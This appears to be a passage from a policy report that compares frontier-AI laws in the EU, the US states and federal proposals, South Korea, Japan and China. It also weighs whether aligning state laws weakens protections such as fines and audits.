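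### Postponed duties and rival federal plans

In 2026 the EU also eased some of its rules by adopting the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. One of the main reasons for the delay was that technical standards were missing. The duties for frontier models stayed in force. A hospital buying an AI system therefore has to wait for some protections, even if the developer of the underlying model already reports to the AI Office.

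The delay also shows a risk of linking law to standards, since companies could reasonably complain that without the standards they did not know how to comply. The states could start sooner because they let developers describe their own methods, but as a result the states have less basis for calling a method inadequate.

In the United States, the main threat to the current arrangement is preemption, where federal law overrides state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court and restrict some federal broadband funding, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lasting national rule would need an act of Congress.

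OpenAI and Anthropic both want federal legislation but disagree about what should happen to state laws. In his essay, OpenAI's Lehane calls for a "single national frontier safety regime" and says that large states' laws should make one easier to write. He does not explicitly ask Congress to override those laws, and he accepts that they will not all be identical. Still, a single regime would leave states little room to demand more from frontier developers.

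Anthropic would accept preemption only if Congress passed a law at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. If Congress passed a weak disclosure law, Anthropic would therefore want New York and Illinois to keep their own laws. Anthropic thinks even a strong federal law should displace state rules only on the subjects it covers, such as testing models for catastrophic risks. It also wants courts to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, and it opposes giving companies immunity from lawsuits for following the federal law.

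Congress has not chosen between these positions. In July Lehane praised recent work by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as a productive step. By early December there were three major proposals, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended harm to others.

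All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In that respect they are closer to Anthropic's position than to a single national regime. All would go further than the voluntary White House Accord, but none has passed, and a bill that displaced state laws might still attract more Republican votes.

### South Korea, Japan and China

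South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the Western laws on frontier models. Its implementing decree uses the same threshold as the three states, 10^26 operations. Developers of models that meet this and other criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. A developer could probably reuse much of its Californian framework to comply.

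South Korea's Act differs in enforcement and scope. Fines reach only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. The Act also aims to promote the country's AI industry, and includes duties for "high-impact" uses such as healthcare and lending. It combines in one law matters that the EU regulates through different parts of the AI Act and that American states usually treat separately.

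Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no comparable duties for frontier developers. Companies are asked to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses and offer guidance, but the Act sets no fines. The government mainly wants to encourage AI research and adoption. A developer can show Japanese officials the same safety framework it publishes in California, but they have no statutory test to apply to it and may not have the same power to act on it.

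China has binding rules with partly different purposes. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering them to the public. The services' output must uphold "core socialist values" as well as respect privacy and avoid discrimination. A later rule requires labels on AI-generated content, which the EU and South Korea also require in some form.

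China also has a numerical pass mark, which the Western laws lack. Under a 2024 technical document from its cybersecurity standards committee, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it is supposed to refuse. This target is possible because the state has decided which answers are unacceptable, including some political ones. A Western regulator could use the same method, for example to test whether models refuse requests for help attacking a power company, without adopting China's list of subjects. But the regulator would learn little about catastrophic risk from a company's overall score on the Chinese test.

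China's government has been discussing a broader AI law for several years. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised to speed up legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026), from the Chinese outlet ifeng. A law that covered loss of control or dangerous weapons could overlap more with the European and American rules. But the existing content controls would remain, and no foreign government is likely to recognise a certificate that depends on them.

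### Does alignment weaken protection?

New York is the strongest evidence that aligning laws can weaken them. When legislators adopted California's approach, they cut the maximum fines by 90%. MultiState notes that the final law also omits the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. California had also removed audits to satisfy opponents. If states copy one another's laws, they may also copy the concessions that industry won in the first.

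But New York might not have enforced its stricter text. The governor might have refused to sign it without the changes, and the federal government might have challenged it more vigorously if it had stood alone. In most states, large developers would otherwise have faced no frontier safety law. A weak law in three populous states can also protect people elsewhere, because anyone can read a published framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes practically every major developer worldwide.

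Illinois then raised the common standard by requiring audits from 2028, two years before California's would have begun. Lehane now includes independent audits, a requirement that two states had dropped, among the elements that other states should copy. OpenAI's support may be partly tactical, since uniform audits would spare it several different ones.

The auditor examines a developer's internal controls and checks whether it complies with the Act, including the promises in its own framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily. Investors and journalists would at least learn whether the company kept its promises, which they could not find out under the voluntary frameworks.

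Companies also tend to follow the strictest rule when maintaining several procedures would cost more. A developer preparing for European and Illinois deadlines has little reason to wait 15 days before telling California about a blackout. Publishing a more detailed framework for New York gives Californians more information too. However, one jurisdiction's fines do not carry over to another. A model that falls between the European and American compute thresholds may also get a full assessment in Europe without any duty to publish the results in the United States.

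Matching definitions could also discourage a state from improving its law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer in line with scientific literature and accepted standards. This gives assessments a formal way to influence the law. If California lowers its threshold to 10^25 operations because of new research, its definition will match Europe's but no longer match those of New York and Illinois, unless those states amend their laws too.
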